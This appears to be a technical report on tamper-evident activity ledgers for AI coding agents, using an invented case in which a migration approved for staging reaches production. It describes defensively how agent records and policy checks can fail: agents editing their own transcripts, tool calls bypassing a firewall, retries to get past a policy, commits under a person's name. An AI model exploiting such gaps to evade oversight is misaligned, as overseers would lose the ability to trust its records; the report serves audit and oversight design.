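# Activity ledgers for AI-assisted engineering: what to record and how to make the record tamper-evident

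## What an activity ledger is and what it is for

An activity ledger is an append-only, ordered record of an AI agent's actions, their setting and their approvals. An organisation keeps it so that other people can check it later. "Append-only" means that software adds new entries at the end and never rewrites old ones. Each entry, called an event record, describes one action, approval or change of state. The agents in this report write software by editing code and running tests and commands, and some can access the databases that a business runs on.

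The idea of an activity ledger predates AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) computer security glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. An *audit trail* must also be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the events that led to an operation and its result. An activity ledger has to meet this second standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies much the same standard to agents in general, saying that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it.

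### How a coding agent acts

A language model can only produce text, so other software has to open files and run programs for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, a set of instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a command, edit a file or use a service. If the model makes a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model responds with a message.

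The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a coding agent, uses the word for the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's context. Every tool call passes through the harness, so it is the obvious place to write a log, and most products write it there. But if a tool call starts a script that starts twenty other programs, the harness may capture only the first command and the final output. The closing message to the user ("I fixed the bug and all tests pass") is weaker evidence than the log because it is only text the model generated.

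### Basic vocabulary

A repository holds a project's files and their saved history, and most teams manage theirs with Git. The workspace is the directory, on a machine or in a container, where the agent reads and changes files. A commit is a saved state of the repository. According to Git's *Branches in a Nutshell*, it points to a snapshot of the files and contains the author's name and email address, a message, and pointers to the commits directly before it. A branch is a movable name that points to one commit. On disk it can be a 41-byte file, so creating or deleting one takes almost no work. Uncommitted changes exist only in the workspace, and a workspace that has them is "dirty" in Git's terminology.

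Pushing a branch copies its commits to a shared server. A pull request is a request to review the pushed branch and merge it into the project's main line. A squash merge adds all the branch's changes to the main line as a single new commit.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice it changes whenever the data change. Git identifies every commit by its hash. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those data. Someone who alters a ledger entry can instantly compute a new hash for it, but can't produce a valid new signature without the secret key.

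An approval is a person's recorded consent to an action or to a stated set of actions.

### The "billing" case

The following invented case involves a migration (a script that changes the structure or contents of a database) and two copies of a system: staging, where engineers rehearse changes, and production, which customers use.

1. Dana, an engineer, assigns an agent the task of fixing issue 142 in the repository "billing".
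2. The agent creates a workspace and a branch.
3. The agent edits a migration file.
4. The agent runs the tests.
5. Dana approves running the migration on staging.
6. The migration runs on production.
7. The agent pushes the branch.
8. A squash merge closes the pull request, and the branch disappears.

Events 5 and 6 do not match, and the list alone does not explain why. The agent may have picked the wrong database. A configuration file may have given the production address under the name "staging", in which case the agent did what Dana had approved and the result was still wrong. Or Dana may have agreed to the production run in a conversation that no system recorded. Each explanation involves a different fault and needs a different repair. Someone who has only the repository cannot tell which is correct, because after event 8 the main line contains one new commit with a migration file, and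 that commit would look the same whether the migration had run on staging, on production or nowhere.

### Records that resemble a ledger

Teams that use coding agents already have plenty of records, and it is tempting to think that one of them will do.

A debugging log contains whatever messages a program's developers expected to need when looking for faults. For event 6, it might record "migration complete" but not the database address. Developers can change the format at any time, and systems routinely discard old logs to save space.

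An observability trace is richer. It records a run's model calls and tool calls with their timings, and often their full inputs and outputs, so that engineers can find slow or failing steps. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, calls the trace a "mutable analysis artifact" because a database administrator can alter or delete entries without detection. On 4 June 2026 Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven tracing tools and found none that offered cryptographic tamper-evidence for stored traces. The survey comes from the developer of a competing system and relies on documentation rather than tests, but a vendor would probably advertise tamper-evidence if its tool had it. A ledger can use the same data as a trace, but it adds protection against undetected changes, and its fields are chosen with a later reader in mind.

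The chat transcript comes closer than either, at least in content. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file in the user's home directory. That file could well show the exact command behind event 6. But the agent can run any command its user can, so both Dana and the agent can edit the file unless a permission rule or some other barrier prevents it. The conversation the model works from is an even poorer record, because the harness compacts it when it grows too long, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

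Git history records the states of files. It is good evidence for the content of event 3 if the edit reached a commit that still exists. It does not record the test run, the approval or the migration unless somebody mentions them in a commit message.

The word "ledger" can also refer to notes that an agent keeps for its own use. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Ledger that tracks which files a coding agent has read, what it has changed since and which commands it has tried. Before each step, the system gives the model a compact summary of this state, and it blocks some pointless repetitions. On 500 benchmark tasks, an agent using GPT-5 mini solved 64.2% on its first attempt with Ledger, up from 56.2% without it, and total cost fell by 28.9%. These notes help the agent work, but they would serve an investigator badly,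 because the system creates no observation record for a failed or truncated read and regenerates the summary at every step instead of adding to it. An investigator may care most about the failed attempts and the information the model had at the time.

Osmani (2024), in *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding*, recommends another kind of note, a file in the repository where the AI tool records what it did, why and how. Osmani likens these records to "notes-to-self" and tells readers to verify them regularly. Such a file can help a new colleague understand a design, but as evidence about event 6 it is only the agent's own account of what it did.

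### Five purposes and what each one needs

NIST's *Audit Trails*, a chapter of its introductory handbook on computer security, lists individual accountability, reconstruction of events, intrusion detection and problem analysis as the main benefits of audit trails. It recommends that an event record give the time, the user ID, the program or command, and the result. It adds that command parameters matter, because knowing that a user tried to delete a log file is far more useful than knowing only that the user issued a delete command.

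With coding agents, the user ID on this list may not show whether a person or the model originated a command. If the harness runs under Dana's account, the commands Dana types and those the model proposes carry the same ID. The classic minimum would then attribute event 6 to Dana, which may be the point in dispute.

For a ledger of agent activity, five purposes cover most of the ground.

| Purpose | Question in the "billing" case | Fields it depends on | Strength of proof it usually needs |
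|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a failure | How did the migration reach production? | Commands with arguments, order, target system, results, failed attempts | An ordinary log, if nobody involved has a reason to alter it |
| Checking authorisation | Did anyone allow the production run? | Approver, exact action and target approved, time, rule in force | A record that neither the agent nor the approver can quietly edit |
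| Reviewing a change | Did the tests run on the code under review? | Commit hash, changed lines, test command and result | Git's hashes, plus tests that the reviewer can repeat |
| Undoing work | What did the files and the database contain before? | Earlier contents or a backup reference, list of affected systems | Little, but the backup has to exist and work |
| Showing evidence to an outsider | Why should a customer believe the company's account? | The fields relevant to the dispute, plus who signed the record and when | Proof that holds without trust in the company |

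A ledger that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why with a small formal result in *Auditable Agents*. Testing a machine-checkable rule π against a record L gives "comply", "violate" or ⊥, which stands for "undecidable from this record". If π needs a field that is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥, however many events the record contains. They concede that the result is not deep, but it matters in practice. Suppose a rule says that a production migration needs an earlier approval naming production. If the ledger stores event 5 as "Dana approved migration", with no field for the target, nobody can tell from the ledger whether event 6 broke the rule. Undoing the migration, however, requires a copy of the old data, and the target of the approval is irrelevant.

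For authorisation, a ledger also needs to record the kind of permission each action had, a field that older systems could often do without. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a software classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Anthropic states that this is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions from version 2.1.283 on. An action that goes ahead in this mode has permission in some sense, but no person consented to it. If the ledger stores only "allowed", readers can't distinguish such an action from one that a person approved.

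Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so a user can reverse event 3 with a few keystrokes. According to the same documentation, the snapshots do not cover actions on databases, external services or deployments. For event 6, an engineer can use a ledger to identify which database to repair and which script changed it, but the lost data have to come from a backup.

The purposes also differ in how strong the proof must be. Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a record in four levels. At the first, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link binds them together. The third is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. The fourth has signed entries that a third party can verify without relying on the original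 system. The first level is enough for an engineer who wants to find out why a test failed this morning, but a company facing a claim for damages needs cryptographic protection. Without it, as the technical document *NovaFabric* (2026) puts it, "a tampered trace looks exactly like a genuine one".

Even the top level leaves room for doubt when the company holds the signing key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) match the proof to the audience. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. Where two organisations have agreed on an auditor in advance, a public log or a time-stamping service run by a third party may be cheaper and simpler. Where the parties have not agreed on anyone, they recommend publishing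 fingerprints of the record on a public blockchain. They built a system of this last kind, and they base their ranking on an analysis of who must trust whom, not on experience with real disputes. Even so, a team should decide whom it will have to convince before it pays for stronger proof.

In the "billing" case, the reader could be Dana's manager or a customer whose invoices are now wrong. Either would need to know what ran, who allowed it, and whether the record can be trusted. To show what ran, the ledger needs the exact command and the database it actually reached, whatever the configuration called that database. Dana's approval covers staging, so the reader has to look for a second approval or a standing rule that allowed the production run. If the harness ran the migration and also wrote the only entry about it, even a perfect chain of hashes and signatures establishes only that the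 entry has not changed since the harness wrote it. The chain doesn't establish that the entry was true or that no others are missing, and Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude completeness from what their recorder guarantees.

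## Recording where the work happened: workspaces, branches and commits

In the invented "billing" case, the migration in event 6 ran from a particular directory on a particular machine, using a particular version of the migration file, but the repository shows none of this after event 8. A ledger can preserve these details only by recording them when each action happens, because many of the names involved will soon refer to something else or to nothing.

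### The location fields

Nine fields cover most of what a later reader needs. A worktree, in the fourth row, is one of several working directories attached to the same repository. Untracked files are workspace files that nobody has added to Git.

| Field | What it settles | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Machine or container identity | Whose files and network settings the agent used | The container may be gone by the time anyone looks |
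| Resolved absolute path | The directory where the command ran, after following symbolic links | The same path exists on many machines |
| Repository address | Which server copy the work came from or went to | The address does not identify a version |
| Worktree | Which working directory of the repository the agent used | Git can reuse the name after a removal |
| Branch name | Which line of work the commits belonged to | The branch can point to another commit a minute later |
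| Base commit | The saved state from which the agent started | It omits uncommitted files |
| Resulting commit | What the agent saved | It does not show which commands ran |
| Hashes of uncommitted and untracked files | Which unsaved versions a command could have read | A hash cannot restore a file |
| Target environment | Which database or service the command reached | A label such as "staging" may be wrong |

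A path is of little use without the machine it was on, because containers started from the same image all have the same directories. "/work/billing-142" could exist in fifty of them at once. Many of these containers are also short-lived. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, for example, works in its own ephemeral environment, according to GitHub's documentation page *Managing agent sessions*. It makes sense to record the hash of the container's image as well as the container's ID, since the image often still exists after the container is gone.

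A branch name has a similar problem. The agent's branch existed only from event 2 to event 8, and it moved with every commit. Someone who looks up the name a month later may find a new branch unrelated to issue 142.

Hashes of uncommitted files matter because a file can run in production before it is committed. The eight events include no separate event for a commit, but the agent must have committed the migration file between events 3 and 7. If it did so after event 6, production received a migration that no commit yet contained, and the file that reviewers later merged may differ from the one that ran. The ledger can store the migration file's hash at event 6, computed with `git hash-object` so that a reader can compare it directly with the file's hash in the later commit.

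Teams usually configure Git to ignore local settings files because they contain passwords, and these files are also a likely place for a database address. A new worktree contains only files from the commit, so a person or a setup script has to copy the settings in. If a mislabelled address in one of these files caused event 6, Git's normal list of changed and untracked files would not include that file. The ledger should therefore record a hash of each ignored settings file that a command uses. It should also record the target environment's label, along with the address and database name of the actual connection.

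Some tools save the files themselves instead of hashes. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to *Agent Flight Recorder*) describes an editor extension that monitors GitHub Copilot's log output and saves snapshots of the agent's edits as commits in a separate background repository. A test with 18 students produced valid data from 16. One of the other two had used the command-line version of Copilot, which the extension does not cover. Even among the 16, the extension missed changes that one group's agent made through the command line instead of the editor's edit tool. Hashing the workspace before and after every command would have shown that files had changed, whichever tool changed them.

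### What a commit hash proves

A commit hash fixes the content of every file in the commit, the message, the stated author and date, and the hashes of the parent commits. Each parent's hash fixes the hashes of its own parents, so one hash fixes the whole history behind the commit, much as in a hash chain. If the ledger stores the full commit hash at event 7, anyone who later obtains a copy of that commit can check that it is the same one.

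The hash proves much less about how the commit was made. Git takes the author's name and email address from settings that the user can set to anything, so Dana and the agent can each commit under the other's name. The user can also choose the date. A commit doesn't contain a branch name, so its hash can't show which branch it was on.

Branches are easy to rewrite. Amending replaces the latest commit with a new one. Rebasing re-creates a series of commits on a different base. A force-push overwrites the server's copy of a branch with one that no longer contains its earlier commits. These operations do not alter existing commits, but they can leave old ones unreachable, meaning that no branch, tag or other name leads to them.

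Git eventually deletes unreachable commits. Some protection comes from the reflog, a local list of the commits to which each branch has pointed. Git's configuration reference gives these defaults:

- Reflog entries expire after 90 days.
- Entries for commits that the branch no longer contains expire after 30 days.
- Cleanup deletes unreachable objects (the stored files, directories and commits) once they are more than two weeks old.
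- Git's administrative record of a missing worktree expires after three months.

The 30-day limit mostly affects versions from before an amend or a rebase. According to the reference, the period is shorter because these versions are not part of the current project, but an investigator may want exactly these versions.

Git does not guarantee any of these periods. Automatic cleanup starts only when a repository has accumulated enough loose objects, about 6,700 by default, so a quiet repository may keep old commits for much longer. Commits can also disappear sooner, because deleting a branch deletes its reflog and anyone who controls the repository can set the periods to "now". To keep commits longer, a team can set the periods to "never" or supply a command that lists objects for Git to treat as recent. The simplest protection is to keep a ref (a named pointer, such as a branch) to each commit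 that the ledger mentions, because Git's cleanup does not remove a commit while a ref leads to it.

### Signed commits and signed pushes

A signature on a commit partly fixes the problem of self-declared authors. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent has signed every commit since April 2026, and GitHub marks these commits as "Verified". A reader who trusts GitHub to protect the key can conclude that the agent's service produced the commit. But if an agent on Dana's laptop can use her signing key, it can put her valid signature on commits she has never seen.

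Commit signatures also don't cover the branch. *Signed git pushes*, a post on a blog site for Linux kernel developers, gives the example of a developer who signs dangerous experimental code and pushes it to a branch whose name warns against using it. Someone else can put the same commits on another branch, or in another copy of the repository, and every signature remains valid.

Git's remedy is the signed push. The person pushing signs a certificate listing which commits should go to which branch in which repository, and the server can check and store it. A one-time value from the server guards against reuse of an old certificate. The stored certificate would be good evidence for event 7, but the server has to support signed pushes, and according to the undated post, the vast majority of public hosts have the feature turned off.

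*On Omitting Commits and Committing Omissions* (Torres-Arias et al., 2016) describes how an attacker could exploit the same weakness. An attacker who controls the server can leave every signed commit intact and change only where the branches point. A developer might then receive an old version without a security fix, or merge code that was never meant for that branch. The paper proposes a signed log of branch positions as a defence. The open-source project gittuf builds on this idea by keeping such a log inside the repository, along with rules about who may change which branch, so that anyone with a copy can check both. gittuf could give a ledger strong evidence about events 7 and 8, but not event 6, because running a migration doesn't move a branch.

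Even without signatures, the server can record what each push changes. According to Git's documentation for the receiving side of a push, the server can run a script, called a hook, that receives the old hash, new hash and name of each ref in the push. The old hash is forty zeros if the ref is new, and the new hash is forty zeros if the push deletes the ref. This is enough to record a force-push or a deletion. If a push fails, Git deletes the temporary directory holding the incoming objects, so the hook has to log the attempt. Teams that use a hosted service often can't install such hooks and have to rely on the host's event log.

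### Parallel agents in separate worktrees

A team that runs several agents at once can give each its own worktree so they do not overwrite each other's files. In a variation on the invented case, a second agent works on issue 150 in "billing" at the same time, in the same container and under the same user account. According to the worktree manual, Git (2025), each worktree has its own HEAD, which identifies the branch or commit now in use, and its own index, which holds the file versions selected for the next commit. The worktrees share the branches, the saved history and, by default, the repository's configuration. The machine, account and repository address would therefore be identical in both agents' records.

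The branch name usually distinguishes two agents' worktrees, because Git refuses to check out a branch in one worktree while another is using it. But a force option overrides this, and a worktree can have no branch at all. If both agents are on the same branch and the second one commits, the branch moves for both, so the first agent's untouched files now differ from the branch's latest commit. A ledger with only the branch name and a list of modified files would make it look as though the first agent had reversed the second one's work. Recording the worktree path and base commit in each entry prevents that mistake.

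A worktree's name is a poor permanent identifier because Git derives it from the last part of the path, adds a number if the name is taken, and can reuse it after the worktree is removed. The harness can get the path, commit and branch together from `git worktree list --porcelain`, whose output format stays the same across Git versions.

Separate worktrees don't isolate databases, network ports or login credentials. If both agents ran migrations on staging, the clash would show up in the target-environment field.

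The location part of the record for event 2 could look like this. The case and its values are invented, and a real record would contain the full hashes.

```
event:               2, workspace and branch created
time:                2026-09-14 09:02:11 UTC
machine:             build-04, container c-7f3a
container image:     sha256:91d0...
path:                /work/billing-142
repository:          git.example.com/acme/billing
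worktree:            billing-142
branch:              agent/issue-142
base commit:         4e1c9a7...
resulting commit:    none
uncommitted files:   none
untracked files:     none
ignored settings:    config/local.env, hash 5d77...
target environment:  none contacted
```

The second-to-last line may be the most valuable. If a backup contains a settings file with the same hash, an investigator can see which address "staging" referred to when the agent started. If the file's hash had changed by event 6, the investigator would know to look for whoever changed it.

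### The push and the squash merge

The record for event 7 combines the state of the workspace with the change on the server.

```
event:               7, branch pushed
time:                2026-09-14 10:47:30 UTC
machine:             build-04, container c-7f3a
path:                /work/billing-142
worktree:            billing-142
local branch:        agent/issue-142
base commit:         4e1c9a7...
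pushed commit:       b83f02d...
tree hash:           77ac310...
uncommitted files:   none
untracked files:     none
ignored settings:    config/local.env, hash 5d77...
target environment:  git.example.com/acme/billing
branch on server:    agent/issue-142
  old position:      0000000... (new branch)
  new position:      b83f02d...
force-push:          no
push certificate:    none
```

The tree hash covers only the files and directories in the commit, not the author, date, message or parents. It is useful at event 8, when the squash merge replaces the agent's commits. GitLab's help page *Squash and merge* explains that the squash commit has a different hash. Its only parent is the previous commit on the main line, so it doesn't point back to b83f02d. Deleting the branch then removes the usual way to find the agent's own commits.

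Event 8 involves two changes of position, and the record needs both.

```
event:               8, pull request squash-merged, branch deleted
time:                2026-09-14 13:20:05 UTC
machine:             git.example.com (no workspace)
repository:          git.example.com/acme/billing
source commit:       b83f02d...
target branch:       main
  old position:      6a90e15...
  new position:      d2c4b71... (squash commit)
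tree hash:           e05b8c2...
deleted branch:      agent/issue-142
  old position:      b83f02d...
  new position:      0000000... (deleted)
source kept under:   refs/ledger/issue-142
```

With these two records, a reader can connect the squash commit to the agent's work without relying on the repository's history. The records also show something the pull request might not: the agent started from commit 4e1c9a7, but by the time of the merge, other people's changes had moved the main line to 6a90e15. The squash commit's tree contains their changes as well as the agent's, so its hash differs from the one at event 7. The tests in event 4 ran before the merge, in the agent's workspace, so they did not test the exact state that reached the main line. If the main line had not moved, the two tree hashes would match, and comparing them would be enough to show that the squash had changed no file.

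The last line of the record deals with the expiry of commits. Suppose the agent wrote one version of the migration, committed it, ran it on production and then corrected it before the push. The version that damaged the data would exist only in an intermediate commit, and the squash commit would contain only the corrected file. Without a ref that keeps the intermediate commit reachable, Git may delete it within weeks, and the hash in the ledger would identify a file that nobody has. Some hosts keep their own ref to the last commit of a pull request after the merge, but a team should check that its host does before relying on it.

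### Linking commits to agent sessions

A commit points to files, while the log of an agent's session may contain the commands the agent ran, including the one behind event 6. Several makers of coding tools now link commits to session logs.

According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit by the agent names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. The commit message also includes a trailer, a labelled line at the end, with a permanent link to the session log. The co-author line shows who started the task, but it isn't evidence that this person approved a particular command.

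Entire (2026), a command-line tool that hooks into Git and several coding agents, also uses a trailer, but with an ID instead of a web address. The ID leads to a session snapshot containing the prompts, transcript and tool calls behind the commit. (Entire calls the snapshot a "checkpoint", a term that means something else in the design of tamper-evident logs.) Entire's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains why the tool does not use Git notes, which are comments stored outside the commit they describe. Notes are tied to the commit's hash, which changes with every amend or rebase, and normal pushes don't include them. A trailer is part of the commit message, so it usually carries over to the new commit.

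The Agent Trace format links in the other direction, from a separate record to the commit. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for recording which lines of code came from a person or a model, with an optional address for the conversation behind them. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a supporting post, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among the format's other backers. A valid record needs only a version, an ID, a time and a list of files with line ranges. The commit is optional, and without it a reader can't tell which version of a file the line numbers refer to. The draft is still rough. Its sample records give the version as "0.1.0", but its schema accepts only two numbers separated by a dot.

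A link to a session log is useful as evidence only if the log stays available and unchanged. GitHub keeps the session logs on its own servers. Users can archive cloud sessions but not delete them, although they can delete sessions that ran locally. GitHub itself could still alter or remove a log, and a reader couldn't detect an alteration from the link because a web address records only the log's location, not its content.

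Entire keeps its snapshots in the team's own repository. Until recently they all went onto one shared branch, and repositories that enabled the tool before version 0.10.0 still work that way unless someone switches them. By default, each snapshot now gets its own ref, as Entire's storage documentation explains. Entire's *Introducing Ref-Based Checkpoint Storage* (2026) cites speed and the need to stop parallel agents from competing to update the same branch. The change also makes deletions harder for an auditor to detect. Removing an old snapshot from a shared branch changes every later commit hash, but with separate refs someone can delete one snapshot without altering the others, and the only sign would be a trailer whose ID no longer matches any snapshot.

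The trailer itself may also be lost at event 8. Entire's *Checkpoints* warns that GitLab's squash merges drop trailers by default, and recommends a message template that includes the text of all the original commits. GitHub's link can be lost in the same way when the squash commit gets a new message. Agent Trace leaves the handling of rebases and merges to each implementation. It allows a hash of each range of lines so that a tool can find code that has moved, but its examples use murmur3, a fast hash that offers no protection against deliberate forgery. The open-source tool agentdiff digitally signs each record of which lines an agent wrote, which protects the record itself from later edits.

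Event 6 is harder for all these tools because it produces no commit. Entire saves a permanent snapshot only when someone commits. If the migration ran in a session that changed no files, somebody would have to attach that session by hand. Attaching it can mean amending the latest commit, which changes the commit's hash, so the ledger would have to record both hashes. Entire's instructions also show a prompt that lets the developer decline to link a commit to the session. If the tool can't reach a separate repository configured for the snapshots, it prints a warning and the code push still goes ahead. These are reasonable choices for a tool that shouldn't interrupt people's work, but they mean that a commit without a link may still have come from an agent.

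The location fields also record little. Agent Trace gives file paths relative to the repository and has no standard field for the machine, branch, worktree or target environment, although vendors can add their own. Entire tracks sessions separately in each worktree, but according to its glossary, the worktree ID appears in the names of temporary local branches, which the tool does not push. To find the database behind event 6, an investigator would have to search the commands and output in the session log for its address, which might not be there.

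A ledger can rely much less on commit messages by storing the session ID in every event record, along with the commit hash if there is one. A reader could then find the right session from the record of event 6, even though no commit identifies it.

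## Recording what the agent did and on what basis

The location fields show where a command ran and, if the harness filled them in correctly, which database it reached. For event 6 of the invented "billing" case, a reader also needs to know what the agent asked to do, which rule allowed it and what the action changed. Many logs record all of this as a single line such as "migrate: success".

### Proposal, check, command and effect

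A line in the ledger could refer to any of four events. The model proposes an action by making a tool call. A policy check compares the proposal with a set of rules and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. The harness then runs a command, which may start other programs. Finally, the command has an effect, such as a changed table or an error.

At event 6, these four could disagree even if every component worked as designed. Suppose the model proposed a migration with the option `--env staging`, and the check allowed it because Dana had approved staging. The migration program then looked up "staging" in the settings file, found the production address and connected to it. Accurate records of the proposal and the check would mention only staging, while production would appear only in the connection the program opened and the data it changed.

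Checks can miss this because many examine only the tool call. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a firewall of this kind that intercepts the model's response, sends the tool name and arguments to a separate service, and suspends the agent until the service returns "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call waits up to five minutes for a human reviewer. The firewall doesn't cover calls that bypass its client software. An "allow" entry is therefore good evidence that the service examined certain arguments, but weak evidence about what happened next. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that systems that confine processes and resource access can cover execution paths that checks on tool calls may miss.

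A "block" entry should contain the tool call's arguments, the rule that matched and the rule's version. In a test with 500 harmless tool calls, AEGIS raised six false alarms, all on legitimate database queries that contained an OR condition. Someone who later read only "blocked: SQL injection" would mistake such a query for an attack.

### Two published schemas

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the four things separate in the eight-field schema of their Agent Flight Recorder. Sharif (2026) proposes a more compact format in *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is a work in progress, and this version expires in February 2027.

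Sharif's draft has twelve mandatory fields: record ID, time, agent ID, agent version, session ID, action type, action details, outcome, trust level, the ID and hash of the previous record, and a phase. The phase shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The trust level grades how well the agent's identity has been verified.

| Flight Recorder field | What it contains | Closest requirement in Sharif's draft |
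|---|---|---|
| Intent | Tool name and arguments the model proposed | Tool name and a hash of the parameters |
| Policy evaluation | Rules applied, verdicts, policy version | An outcome such as "denied"; naming the rule is optional |
| Human approval | Approver, prompt shown, time | None; a field for human overrides is optional |
| Execution | Exact command or request sent to the tool | The same hash of the parameters |
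| Effects | Return value, changes, external response or error | An outcome, plus a hash of any tool response |
| Context provenance | Sources read, earlier outputs used, environment | None; a hash of the input is optional |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, tool wrappers and add-on packages | Agent version number |
| Delegation provenance | Requesting agent, the event in its log behind the request, authority passed on | Receiving agent's ID and trust level, plus a hash of the task |

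The designs differ most in whether they keep content or only hashes. To protect privacy, Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and tells organisations that need them to store them in a separate system. Without that separate copy, a reader of event 6 can only test guesses, for example by hashing the command with `--env staging` and with `--env production` to see which one matches. Even a successful guess wouldn't reveal the database if its address came from the settings file. An outsider could test guesses about customer names in the same way, so a hash protects short, predictable values poorly. The Flight Recorder also keeps full contents out of its hash-linked log, but it stores them encrypted, and the operator can disclose individual events to an auditor.

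Sharif's draft has no standard field for the target environment, although implementers can add one to the action details. The Flight Recorder has a field for the environment "in which the action executed". That wording is risky for event 6, because the command ran in a build container and changed a database somewhere else.

Sharif's phase field is useful because a log written after an action can't show that any check took place beforehand. The draft therefore requires software to record a denied or escalated decision before execution. For systems classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act, it calls for two linked records of every action that changes external state, one before and one after. Keeping both records would be sensible for any production command. If the machine crashed halfway through a migration, the earlier record would still show that the migration had permission to start.

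The phase also determines what the outcome "success" means. Before execution, it means that the action may proceed, and afterwards that it completed as intended. But the recording software supplies the phase label, which can be wrong. One "pre-execution" record in the draft's sample trail includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the call finished.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use "intent" to mean the proposed tool call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use it to mean the task or instruction that connects an action to a purpose a person approved. A ledger needs to record both, because a reader has to compare the command behind event 6 with what Dana asked for in event 1.

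### Versions, order and failed attempts

Neither schema requires the name of the model. Sharif makes it optional, and the Flight Recorder's code provenance lists the agent program, tool wrappers and packages. A ledger should record the model's exact identifier, the versions of the harness and tools, and a hash of the configuration, including the agent's instructions and permission rules. These can go in the run's opening entry, with a new entry whenever one of them changes. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the identifier is only the provider's label, because the customer can't hash the model.

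The harness version can matter as much as the model. For example, a new version of Claude Code may start sessions in a different permission mode, so "allowed" could mean something different after an update.

Each entry also needs a run ID and a link to the event that led to it. Sharif's "parent" field contains only the ID of the preceding record, so it shows order but not cause. Surapani and colleagues recommend the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV vocabulary, which includes relations such as "used", "wasGeneratedBy" and "actedOnBehalfOf". With these, a ledger could show that event 6 used the file from event 3 and that the agent acted on behalf of Dana. They warn that such links take more resources to record and search than any other part of a log.

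Order becomes harder to interpret when a harness runs several tool calls at once. The Flight Recorder numbers every entry in a single sequence and can tag calls that ran concurrently. Without the tag, a reader might think the result of call 41 influenced call 42, when the model had proposed both before seeing either result. Sharif's draft allows no branches within a session and requires a separate session for each parallel path. This suits an agent that hands work to other agents, but it is cumbersome for two file reads that happen to overlap. Recording each call's start and end times also reveals overlaps, as long as the times come from the same clock.

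Failed attempts need their own entries. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, a reader can't tell a routine message from an attempt to get around the policy. Each retry should therefore have an attempt number and a link to the attempt before it.

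Sharif's draft distinguishes five outcomes (success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated) and defines nine reasons for a denial. It has no separate outcome for a refusal by the model, which may produce a message but no tool call. A ledger should distinguish refusals from denials, because only a denial shows that a rule worked. Timeouts can also mislead. The harness may stop waiting for a database migration that later finishes, so a retry could run it twice.

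### Records for events 3, 4 and 6

The following records use invented values and omit the location fields already given for event 2. The hashes of the migration file come from `git hash-object`.

```
event:             3, migration file edited
entry:             e-031, run r-142-1
caused by:         e-002 (event 1, task assigned)
versions:          e-001 (model, harness, tools, configuration)
proposed action:   edit_file, db/migrations/0142_totals.sql
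policy check:      workspace-edits, version 3: allow
  person asked:    no
action run:        edit_file, 09:18:40.112 to 09:18:40.131 UTC
effect:            file hash 2f60... -> c41b...
outcome:           success
```

The record for event 4 includes an earlier attempt and identifies the files under test.

```
event:             4, tests run
entry:             e-058, run r-142-1
caused by:         e-031 (event 3)
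versions:          e-001
attempt:           2 (attempt 1: e-052, timeout after 600 s)
proposed action:   shell, "make test"
policy check:      test-commands, version 3: allow
  person asked:    no
command run:       make test, 09:41:07 to 09:46:52 UTC
  files tested:    commit 4e1c9a7 plus migration file c41b...
  connected to:    temporary database in container c-7f3a
effect:            exit code 0; 212 passed, 0 failed, 3 skipped
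  full output:     hash 88e1..., stored separately
outcome:           success
```

Event 6 has several possible explanations, and its record would differ for each. This version assumes the settings file gave the production address under the name "staging".

```
event:             6, migration run
entries:           e-067 (before), e-068 (after), run r-142-1
caused by:         e-064 (event 5, approval)
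versions:          e-001
proposed action:   shell, "./migrate up --env staging"
policy check:      migrations, version 5: allow
  value checked:   environment label "staging"
  approval used:   e-064 (Dana, staging)
command run:       ./migrate up --env staging
                   10:05:13 to 10:05:58 UTC
  script:          db/migrations/0142_totals.sql, hash c41b...
  settings read:   config/local.env, hash 5d77...
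  connected to:    db-prod.example.com, database billing
effect:            exit code 0; schema version 141 -> 142
  reported by:     migration program
outcome:           success
```

The contradiction is now visible because the proposal and the check contain "staging", while the connection went to db-prod. If the agent had chosen the wrong database itself, the proposal would probably contain `--env production`. It would probably also contain that if Dana had agreed to the production run in an unrecorded conversation, so such an entry alone couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

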